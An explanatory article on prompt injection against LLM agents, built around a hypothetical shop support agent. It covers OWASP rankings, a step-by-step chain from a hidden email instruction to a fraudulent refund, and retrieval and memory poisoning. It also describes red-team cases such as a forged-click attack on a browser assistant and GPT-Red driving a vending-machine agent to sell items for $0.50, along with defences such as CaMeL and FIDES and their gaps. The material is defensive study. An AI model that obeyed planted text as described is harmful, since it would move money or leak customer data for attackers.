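Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on the LLM list because it ranked high in both the vote and the incident data. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permissions had become normal. This is a reasonable explanation for the rise, though readers cannot tell from the ranking whether each agent has become more dangerous or companies are running more of them.

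The people who promote this result often have a commercial interest in it. In OWASP's September announcement, the co-founder of Zenity, which makes security products for agents, says that expert opinion and actual incidents match most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Their argument still matches that of the systems papers.

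Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because a system can repair its own security gaps only if it can change itself. He also doubts that anyone can approve an agent's behaviour in advance. That doubt is reasonable for an agent that maintains software, but it hardly applies to a refund cap, which compares two numbers and doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

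A risk can fall in the OWASP ranking without becoming a smaller problem. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened the entry, which now includes programs that automatically fetch images or links named in the model's output. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks on the list being more urgent. The shop's agent sends its output to strangers all day, so improper output handling may well matter more to the shop than the fourth-ranked risk.

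### Why prompt injection is still first

OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, despite few recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reason: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a defence effect. On this view, the low count reflects the money companies spend on protection.

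The low count could also have other causes. Companies may not report these incidents, and public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that other people have installed and need to fix. If a stranger's email gets the shop's agent to issue a refund, the shop has no product to patch and little reason to publicise the incident. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey for SailPoint in which 23% of organisations said that someone had tricked their agents into revealing credentials. SailPoint sells identity-security software, and the figure doesn't separate prompt injection from other tricks, but it suggests that many cases stay private.

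Under-reporting lowers the count for every entry, however, so it could explain the ranking only if it affected prompt injection more than the others. That is possible, because a company can discover a data leak without ever finding the sentence in an email that caused it.

OWASP's classifiers may also have filed prompt injections under other headings. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle and three final impacts at the centre. One attack can pass through every ring, so the count depends on how attacks are labelled, as does Gartner's 80% forecast. If a hostile email makes the shop's agent leak an address, a classifier that chooses one label based on the visible result would record the attack only as disclosure.

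The OWASP categories overlap. When OWASP reviewed eight incidents from early 2026, it mapped each one to both the LLM list and the agentic list, according to Claw Times. A direct test would be to take a random sample of the incidents now filed under disclosure and excessive agency, let human readers apply several labels to each, and count how many began with planted text.

The voters may also be wrong, and prompt injection may cause fewer losses than security specialists expect. The results for misinformation give this some support. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Mend.io attributes the gap to practitioners being used to thinking about attackers, when many real failures involve none. OWASP accepts the data as a correction to the vote on misinformation but discounts it on prompt injection. Both readings could be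 right, but the counts can't establish that.

The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with what OWASP's own people say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". If defences do keep the count low, they are probably the ones around the model. To show the effect, OWASP would need to know how many attacks companies faced as well as how many succeeded, and compare companies with strong and weak protection.

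Misclassification probably accounts for a good part of the gap, because the entries overlap and this explanation requires no assumption about how well anyone's defences work. Ranking prompt injection first is still defensible, since it is a way into most of the other entries and nobody has a complete fix for it. But the shop doesn't have to spend money first on detecting hostile emails, because OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will eventually follow the instructions in one.

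### A risk register for the support agent

The shop's priorities depend on its own tools and customers, which no general ranking can reflect. A risk register records each possible harm, its cause, the missing limit and the estimated loss. The figures below are invented.

| Possible harm | Cause and entry point | Missing limit | Events a year × loss each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
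| Refund to a fraudster | Hostile email | Actions | 4 × €5,000 | €20,000 |
| One customer's address in a reply to another | No attacker; search of old tickets | Reading | 10 × €300 | €3,000 |
| Altered parcel tracker copies customer data | Break-in at the courier | Changes | 0.01 × €150,000 | €1,500 |
| Reply promises a discount that does not exist | No attacker; model error | Output | 50 × €20 | €1,000 |
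| Repeated calls run up the model bill | Hostile email or a failed step | Actions | 6 × €100 | €600 |

In a real register, each row would also name an owner and a date for review. The figure for fraudulent refunds comes from a simple product:

expected yearly loss = hostile messages read × share followed × permission × loss per action

Permission is 1 if the program will carry out the action and 0 if it won't. Suppose the agent reads 200 hostile emails a year and follows the instructions in 2% of them, and each success costs €5,000 because the payment key can refund the shop's largest orders. With permission at 1, the expected loss is €20,000 a year. The formula makes it easy to compare controls.

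| Control | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 0.02 × 1 × €5,000 | €20,000 |
| Model follows half as many hostile emails | 200 × 0.01 × 1 × €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Program caps each refund at €50 | 200 × 0.02 × 1 × €50 | €200 |
| Agent loses permission to make refunds | 200 × 0.02 × 0 × €5,000 | €0 |

The cap takes a line or two of code and saves €19,800, while making the model twice as resistant would be technically difficult and save €10,000. The cap also moves fraudulent refunds from first place in the register to last and puts the leaked addresses at the top, so the shop should rank its risks again after each new control.

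Removing the permission looks best in the table, but the formula leaves out the cost of the control. If staff handle 2,000 refunds a year and each one takes €3 of their time, the shop pays €6,000 to avoid the last €200 of fraud. With the cap, staff might handle only the 200 refunds above €50, which would cost €600.

The formula also doesn't account for attackers adapting. A fraudster blocked by the €50 cap can request many small refunds instead. Stealing €20,000 takes 400 refunds of €50, or 20,000 emails at a 2% success rate, which a program can send cheaply. The shop therefore needs a daily limit on total refunds as well as a cap on each one.

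Losses in a bad year can also be well above the average. Even if every hostile email has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the shop will see eight or more successes, and lose at least €40,000, in about one year out of twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will send it again, and the share that succeed could jump from 2% to nearly all of them. The altered parcel tracker is a rare event that ranks third by expected loss, but a loss of €150,000 might close the shop, which is a good reason to deal with it earlier.

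The share of hostile emails whose instructions the agent follows is the hardest number to estimate. The shop can count hostile emails in a sample of its mailbox and look up the permission in the inventory, but it has to run attack tests on its own agent to estimate this share. A small test with no failures proves little. If the true share were 3%, a test with 100 independent messages would still show no failures about one time in twenty.

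Published headlines are a poor substitute for such a test. In Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), the headline figure of 11% is, according to the article, the share of agents that a review called the AI Risk Quadrant classed as having a large attack surface and strong defences. It is not an attack success rate, though the headline claims that only 11% of 100 agents survive a hostile document.

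Finally, a zero in the table applies to one action only. An agent that can't make refunds can still follow a hostile email and send out a customer's address, so the shop has to repeat the calculation for every tool in the inventory. Some losses are hard to express in euros. The €300 for a leaked address might cover the staff time and an apology, but it doesn't include the harm the leak could do to a customer who is hiding from someone.

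## Instructions hidden in the content an agent reads

How often the support agent obeys a hostile email depends on how well it resists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this problem early, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that attackers could affect users remotely because applications had begun to feed models text from arbitrary sources and let them call outside services. They classified the threats and demonstrated several on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

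*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, cites a report by the security company Check Point in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts the company observed. Check Point sells protection against these attacks, and its count would also rise if its detector improved.

### From an email to a refund

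Suppose a fraudster writes to the shop about a broken lamp. Further down, in text that a mail program would not display, the email tells the agent to refund someone else's expensive order to the fraudster's card. The money leaves the shop only if every one of these steps succeeds:

1. The email arrives. This requires an address that strangers can write to, which a support desk can't do without.
2. The program copies the whole message into the model's input, including text that no human reader would see.
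3. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction to follow, which requires the confusion between roles that Edelman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues measured.
4. The model proposes a refund with the fraudster's order number and card. For this, the refund tool has to be available in the same run that reads the email, and the tool's schema has to let the model fill in a card.
5. The program executes the call, because nothing compares the order's owner with the sender or the card with the original payment.
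6. The payment service accepts the request, because the shop's key can refund any order.
7. Nobody notices in time to reverse the payment.

Only the third step is the model's error. The shop can't do much about the first step, but it controls the rest, and some of the fixes take very little work. For example, if the refund tool has no field for a card, the money can only go back to the customer who paid. The shop might still make a refund it didn't owe, but the fraudster gains nothing from it.

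### Where an attacker can plant text

Email is the most obvious way in. The others differ in who can use them and in how long the planted text keeps working.

| Entry point | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text database field, such as a delivery note | Any customer with an account | Until someone edits the record; it returns whenever the agent looks up that order |
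| Document in the knowledge base | Staff, and customers if the shop stores their old tickets | Until someone removes it from the search index; it can affect any customer with a similar question |
| Web page, such as a courier's tracking page | The site's owner, anyone who breaks into the site, and sometimes people who post comments | As long as the page stays up |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, when it summarises what it has read | Every later run, until someone finds and deletes the note |
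| Request data from a browser | The user, and other software in the same browser | Usually one request, unless the program saves it |

Database fields are easy to overlook as a source of hidden instructions because the text comes from the shop's own system. A customer can type instructions into a delivery note, and the agent will receive them as a tool result when it looks up the order months later. A mailbox filter won't catch them because they don't arrive by email.

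Attackers can also plant text in a knowledge base, which is often called retrieval poisoning. The search returns only passages that resemble the current question, so a planted ticket has to resemble something later customers will ask about. If it does, it reaches people who have no connection with the attacker. The planted text doesn't have to contain a command. If a passage falsely states that customers may keep any item under €200 and still get a refund, the model can't tell it from ordinary data, and a detector that looks for instructions will probably let it through.

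The effects of memory poisoning can outlast the original message. If an agent reads a hostile email and saves a note that this customer is entitled to refunds without checks, deleting the email does not remove the note. The planted memory in the ChatGPT app worked this way. SmarterArticles also reports that attackers now plant configuration files, which agents load and trust across sessions.

A customer can change the data a web page sends, even though the shop's own developers wrote the page, because it runs on the customer's computer. Suppose the shop adds a chat window that sends the customer's account number with each question. If the customer substitutes another account number and the program pastes it into the model's input as a fact, the agent will discuss someone else's orders. The program should take the account number from the login session on the server and ignore the one the browser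 sends.

### What the July 2026 attacks had in common

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. One team, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge that click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because it would then read this data silently. Another of the four attacks used poisoned memory.

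OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published that same month, describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. One of its targets was an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT‑Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real machine. It succeeded in everything it tried: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

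The browser assistant and the vending machine both let an unauthorized party use the agent's authority. The assistant treated a forged click as proof that its user wanted something, and the vending machine's agent changed prices and cancelled orders for a party that had no right to do either. Better resistance to hostile text would have helped the vending machine but not the browser assistant, because the forged click started a legitimate task.

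The $0.50 price was the lowest the system allowed, so the agent apparently had an enforced limit, and the limit held. Somebody had set it far too low for a $100 item.

### Marking, training and filtering

The usual first defence tries to stop the model from obeying planted text, the third step in the chain above. In AI TRiSM, most of this falls under runtime inspection and enforcement. The shop's program marks untrusted text and runs a detector on live traffic, and it can log each flagged email and what happened to it. The provider trains the model, and the shop can influence that only by choosing a model version and testing it before approval, which Gartner counts as governance.

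Marking is the simplest of the three. The program puts the email between special markers and tells the model that anything between them is data. A stronger version, usually called spotlighting, also alters the text, for example by putting an unusual character between all the words, so that the source is marked throughout. Marking raises no false alarms because it blocks nothing, and it adds only some extra input. But it works only if the marks affect how the model treats the text, and the role labels that Ye and colleagues tested had little effect, so marking is worth doing but weak on its own.

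Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy, and describes robustness to such attacks as a "hard, open problem". It currently trains an attacking model, GPT‑Red, together with defending models. OpenAI rewards GPT‑Red when an attack works, and rewards the defending models when they resist the attack and finish their original task. Requiring them to finish the task is important because a model could otherwise become safe by refusing most work.

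The training has greatly reduced the share of indirect injections that succeed in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21% of queries. These tests use the same family of automated attackers as the training, so they probably overstate the model's resistance somewhat. OpenAI also tested the earlier GPT‑5.6 for excessive refusals and found normal capabilities unaffected.

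Ranking instructions poses a further difficulty for the shop, because its support agent has to act on what strangers ask for in emails. A coding agent can treat every command in a downloaded file as suspect, but a request such as "please refund my lamp" is both untrusted text and the reason the support agent is running. The model has to tell requests the shop wants to grant from those it doesn't, but both have the same role label, so only a rule about orders and payments can separate them.

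A filter is a separate classifier that looks for injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. A second classifier can block dangerous tool calls before they run. In one coding test, the probes cut the share of successful attacks from 9.26% to 2.05%. In a browser test, the two classifiers together cut it from 2.64% to zero. But in a test where the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded with or without the probes.

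Anthropic's injection tests count missed attacks and not false alarms, which matter a great deal to a business with many honest customers. Customers often write things that resemble an injection, such as "ignore my last email and use the new address". Suppose the shop receives 20,000 emails a year, of which 200 are hostile, about the 1% that Check Point observed. A filter that catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce:

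| | Emails | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 198 | 19,602 |

More than half of the flagged emails come from honest customers. If checking each of the 378 flagged emails takes €3 of staff time, the filter costs €1,134 a year. It would reduce the expected refund fraud in the risk register from €20,000 to €2,000. But if the shop has already capped refunds at €50, the fraud costs only €200 a year and the filter saves €180. The filter may still pay for itself by preventing leaks of customer data, but the shop would need to estimate that separately.

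The calculation also assumes that the 20 missed emails are no more dangerous than the 180 caught. Attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting to them, so the emails that get through may well be the most dangerous.

### Success rates of 2026 models

Published attack success rates for current models range from well under 1% to over 90%, largely because the tests measure different things. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant. Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended.

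The company then built a benchmark from attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic reports the results alongside its own tests. *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells security services to companies that use AI. It adds attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor's staff have found in real products.

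| Test | Model and setting | Attempts | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Fable 5.1; 37 scenarios with code, tools or a graphical interface | 1, then 15 | A harmful action, such as leaking data or making a payment | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
| Stronger coding attacker, reported by Anthropic | Fable 5.1; 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | The agent follows the planted instruction | 56.87% of attempts; 12.80% with probes |
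| Browser test by Anthropic | Fable 5.1; 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | A program confirms that the injection worked | 2.64% of attempts; 0% with both classifiers |
| GPT‑Red test by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra; third-party content | Average per query | The attack redirects the agent beyond the user's request | 0.21% |
| FrontierBreach by PromptArmor | 22 models; long office tasks | 5 | The attacker's objective, such as data theft or ransomware | 2.4% to 91.4% |

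The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. Fable 5.1 fails in 0.1% of single attempts on a fixed set of attacks, but in more than half of attempts when the attacker has trained on the exact test scenarios. Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The shop's true failure rate probably lies between these two figures, which are too far apart to narrow it down much.

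All of the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier passes a request to that model when it flags the request as possibly about hacking, which happened to about 64% of requests in the coding test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against hacking requests had therefore weakened the protection against hidden instructions, and a company that tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed this.

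FrontierBreach reports an attack success rate of 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, far above the 0.21% in OpenAI's test. The number of attempts cannot explain the gap, because five independent attempts at 0.21% would succeed only about 1% of the time. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. PromptArmor advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it has a reason to pick attacks that work. The top two models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 2.4% and 4.3%, with margins of error of 2.2 and 2.9 points, so either could be the more resistant. The difference between those two and Grok 4.5, at 91.4%, is far too large to be chance.

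Test results from one setting also don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when it worked through a graphical interface. The trained attacker did far better against Fable 5.1 and its fallback model in coding than in the graphical interface. A shop whose agent reads email should therefore look for tests with email and tools.

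Developers have not always published such results. In mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection tests for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since included the GPT‑Red results and outside tests by Gray Swan in its card for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

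P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail, so P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that at least one succeeds. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If p is 0.21%, the rate OpenAI measured, P is about 19% after 100 attempts and 50% after about 330.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. It helps the defender when some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of the shop's tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because repetition doesn't help if the task is immune.

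Test results show this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, whereas the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. In the coding test where probes cut the attacker's success rate to 2.05%, 200 independent attempts per scenario should have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 18. The formula therefore often overstates the risk from an attacker who simply keeps trying, though 18 out of 40 is still much worse than the 2.05% alone suggests.

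It can also be too optimistic, since attackers learn. In OpenAI's tests against GPT‑5.1, human testers succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT‑Red in 84% of the same scenarios. An attacker who practises on a copy, as GPT‑Red did with the vending machine, makes most of the failed attempts where the defender can't see them. After thousands of private failures, the shop might receive a single email with a high chance of success, and it would get no warning from its logs or from a limit on emails per sender.

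Attacks on different companies are also linked, because many agents run on the same few models. Wording that works on one agent will probably work on many others, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. A thousand shops with a 1% risk each could therefore go a year without losses and then all lose money in the same week.

These links between attempts also limit what a long record of failed attacks can prove. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the true success rate would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But Willison notes that a more sophisticated attacker could still get through. Willison thinks the leading labs' training has made these attacks much harder, but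 still advises against using an agent in production where an injection could do irreversible damage. By that standard, the shop can let its agent make small refunds to the original card, but it shouldn't let the model decide who receives a customer's address. Designs such as CaMeL prevent untrusted text from determining that kind of decision.

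## Designs that stop untrusted data from choosing actions

If a model will sometimes obey a hostile email, the safest design is one where obeying it has no effect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes this a rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects. The rule has to cover an action's target as well as the choice of action, because a refund to a customer and a refund to a fraudster are the same tool call with different arguments.

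Following the rule makes an agent somewhat less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they run on current kinds of language model. They propose six design patterns that each make an agent safer by preventing it from doing certain tasks.

### Six patterns and what they rule out

In the simplest pattern, the action selector, the model translates a request into one item from a fixed menu and never sees the result of that action. The shop's menu might contain "send the returns form", "send a link to the last order" and "pass to staff". A hostile email can make the model pick the wrong item, but every item is safe to offer a stranger.

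In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An assistant told to send today's schedule to the boss plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can alter the body of the email.

The map-reduce design is for large numbers of documents. A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a very limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice. Ordinary code or a second model then works with those answers. An attacker could get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could also do that by sending a real invoice.

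*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the more general version with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and its answer goes into a named variable that the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a whole program.

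Context minimisation defends against hostile requests. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to extract a huge discount. The program has the model turn the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the answer.

| Pattern | What hostile text can still do | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Pick the wrong menu item | Any task where a later step depends on an earlier result |
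| Plan-then-execute | Change the content of a planned call | Tasks where the agent must read something to find out what to do |
| Map-reduce | Misclassify its own document | Comparing or merging free text from several documents |
| Dual LLM | Put a false value in a variable | Tasks where the planner must understand the text to choose the next step |
| Code-then-execute | Supply false values and choose between planned branches | Tasks whose possible steps nobody can write down in advance |
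| Context minimisation | Distort the query | Conversations that depend on the customer's earlier wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot. They suggest plan-then-execute, the dual LLM or code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant. The shop's agent is between the two, since it serves strangers but also has to look things up and make payments.

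### CaMeL, step by step

In the dual-LLM pattern, an attacker can change a value the plan uses without changing the plan itself. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to send Bob a document, where the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but someone who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the document is sent there.

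Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the trusted request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model doesn't see the results.
3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of a stated type, such as a number or an email address.
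4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLoT* that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions, while the tags and policies protect the data those actions use. Willison adds that the quarantined model has the easier job, so a company could run a small one on its own machines and keep its data private from the large model's provider.

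The shop has to decide what counts as the trusted request. In most descriptions of CaMeL it is the user's instruction, but the shop's instruction comes from a stranger. The shop should therefore give the privileged model only its own fixed request to handle a damage claim, and treat the whole email as data. A simplified program could look like this:

```
email   = read_email(message_id)
number  = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", email.body, int)
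damaged = ask_quarantined("Does it report damage?", email.body, bool)
order   = look_up_order(number)
if damaged:
    refund(order, amount=order.price)
    send_reply(email.sender, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

Suppose a fraudster emails to ask for someone else's expensive order to be refunded to the fraudster's own card. The privileged model never reads the email, so the program stays the same, and the refund tool has no field for a card. The quarantined model may well follow the email's instructions and return the other customer's order number. The interpreter looks up that order, and its tags show that the number came from the email.

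The outcome now depends on the policy. A good one allows the refund only if the order belongs to the email's sender, the mail server has authenticated that sender, and the amount is no higher than the price paid. This denies the fraudster's refund and allows the one for the lamp in order 4417. A policy that accepted only trusted values would also stop the fraud, but it would block every legitimate refund too, because customers send their order numbers by email.

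The policy for replies checks the permitted readers of the data in them. If a different program put the order's delivery address in its reply, the interpreter would block the reply from going to anyone but the shop and the order's owner, because only they may read the address.

Because the shop's request hardly changes, the privileged model would write nearly the same program every time. The shop's developers could instead write and review the program once, and have it forward unusual emails to staff. This would lose some flexibility but remove one of the two models from the decision. A model that writes new plans is more useful for a personal assistant, whose owner asks for something different each time.

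### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and restricts what the labelled data may influence or reach. Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing earlier results, and adds two labels to each piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label records how far to trust the data, and the confidentiality label records who may read it.

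In its simplest form, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and anything that mixes the two is untrusted. A more detailed version records W, the set of people who may have written the data, alongside R, the set who may read it. When the agent combines items 1 and 2, the result has the labels

W = W₁ ∪ W₂  R = R₁ ∩ R₂

When a result combines two items, it has the writers of both, because either may have influenced it, but only people allowed to read both items may read it. Suppose Anna emails a shop and the search brings up an old ticket from Ben. Only Anna and the shop may read her email, and only Ben and the shop may read his ticket. A reply based on both has two possible writers, Anna and Ben, but only the shop may read it, so the program must not send it to Anna. This rule prevents one customer's address from leaking to another even when there is no attacker.

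FIDES checks two policies before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. It may send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

Applying these rules naively would soon stop an agent from working, because a single untrusted email in the model's input makes all of the model's later output untrusted. FIDES therefore stores a tool result in a variable whenever showing it to the model would worsen the conversation's label. A quarantined model can then answer questions about the variable in a restricted format.

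The format of an answer extracted from untrusted text limits how much influence hostile text can have. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, so a policy might let the planning model see either. Free text has no such limit. A short answer can still be harmful, though. An order number from a list of 10,000 carries only about 13 bits, which is too little for a hidden instruction but enough to identify someone else's order, so the shop still has to check that the order belongs to the sender.

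### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the plan, but the data can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In the shop's program, the email determines whether `damaged` is true and therefore whether the refund branch runs. CaMeL's guarantee depends on a sound interpreter, trustworthy tool descriptions and policies that express what the shop wants.

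None of these designs guarantees that a permitted value is true. Suppose the program lets the quarantined model estimate a partial refund for a missing lampshade, up to the €40 price. A hostile email can push the estimate from €5 to €39, and every check will pass. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Kearns notes that researchers have rarely tested such designs in clinical applications, where the most harmful injection may alter a report's content rather than the agent's actions.

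*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a precise version of the basic principle. The proof compares a real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it has no leak that the imaginary agent lacks. Dongol shows that this holds for any plan if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the program permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, and that neither secrets nor the program's refusals affect when the model obeys. It covers leaks but not other unwanted actions, such as a wrong refund.

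The timing of the withdrawal matters because if a plan reads a hostile email, then reads a secret, and then withdraws the email tool, the injected call can run before the withdrawal. Dongol also points out that a program that refuses every call is trivially secure by this definition, so a proof of security needs a separate test of usefulness. The shop's agent would fail such a test under the strict rule, because it has to send replies and make refunds after reading an email.

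The tracking of labels can have gaps too. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found one in CaMeL's handling of branches that a program doesn't take. Suppose the total of an order is secret:

```
small = True
large = True
if order.total > 1000: small = False
if small: large = False
```

At the end, `large` is true exactly when the total exceeds €1,000, so it reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label it secret. For a large order, the interpreter marks `small` as secret but then skips the last line, so the label never reaches `large`. For a small order, it skips the first assignment, so `small` never receives the label. An email sent only when `large` is true would therefore pass the check. An outsider can't write CaMeL's program, so in practice this leak would require a plan that happened to contain such code, or a dishonest user. Garby and colleagues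 built an interpreter without such gaps and verified its guarantees with a proof checker.

FIDES has a related weakness by design. It controls direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would require banning almost every outgoing call after the agent reads something secret.

The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, and one passed another a summary of database records as part of a written instruction. The receiving agent trusted the whole instruction, so a line planted in the database made it email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the tags attached.

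### AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent handles email and files, banking, travel bookings and team chat. The original *AgentDojo* (2024) contained 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. Later versions have 949 such pairs. The benchmark hides the attack where untrusted text would appear, such as in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a program then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring money or sending a message, so no language model has to judge the result.

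Early results showed that this protection could sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections, and FIDES with its policies switched on fell for none. But FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the chat tasks, against 98.8% and 93.3% for the unprotected agent. The stronger reasoning model o1 handled the variables better and recovered part of the loss. The security result slightly overstates how well FIDES would protect a real system, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a company labelling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use.

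In 2026 tests, CaMeL's effect on task completion depended heavily on the model and the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several cooperating agents. It lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

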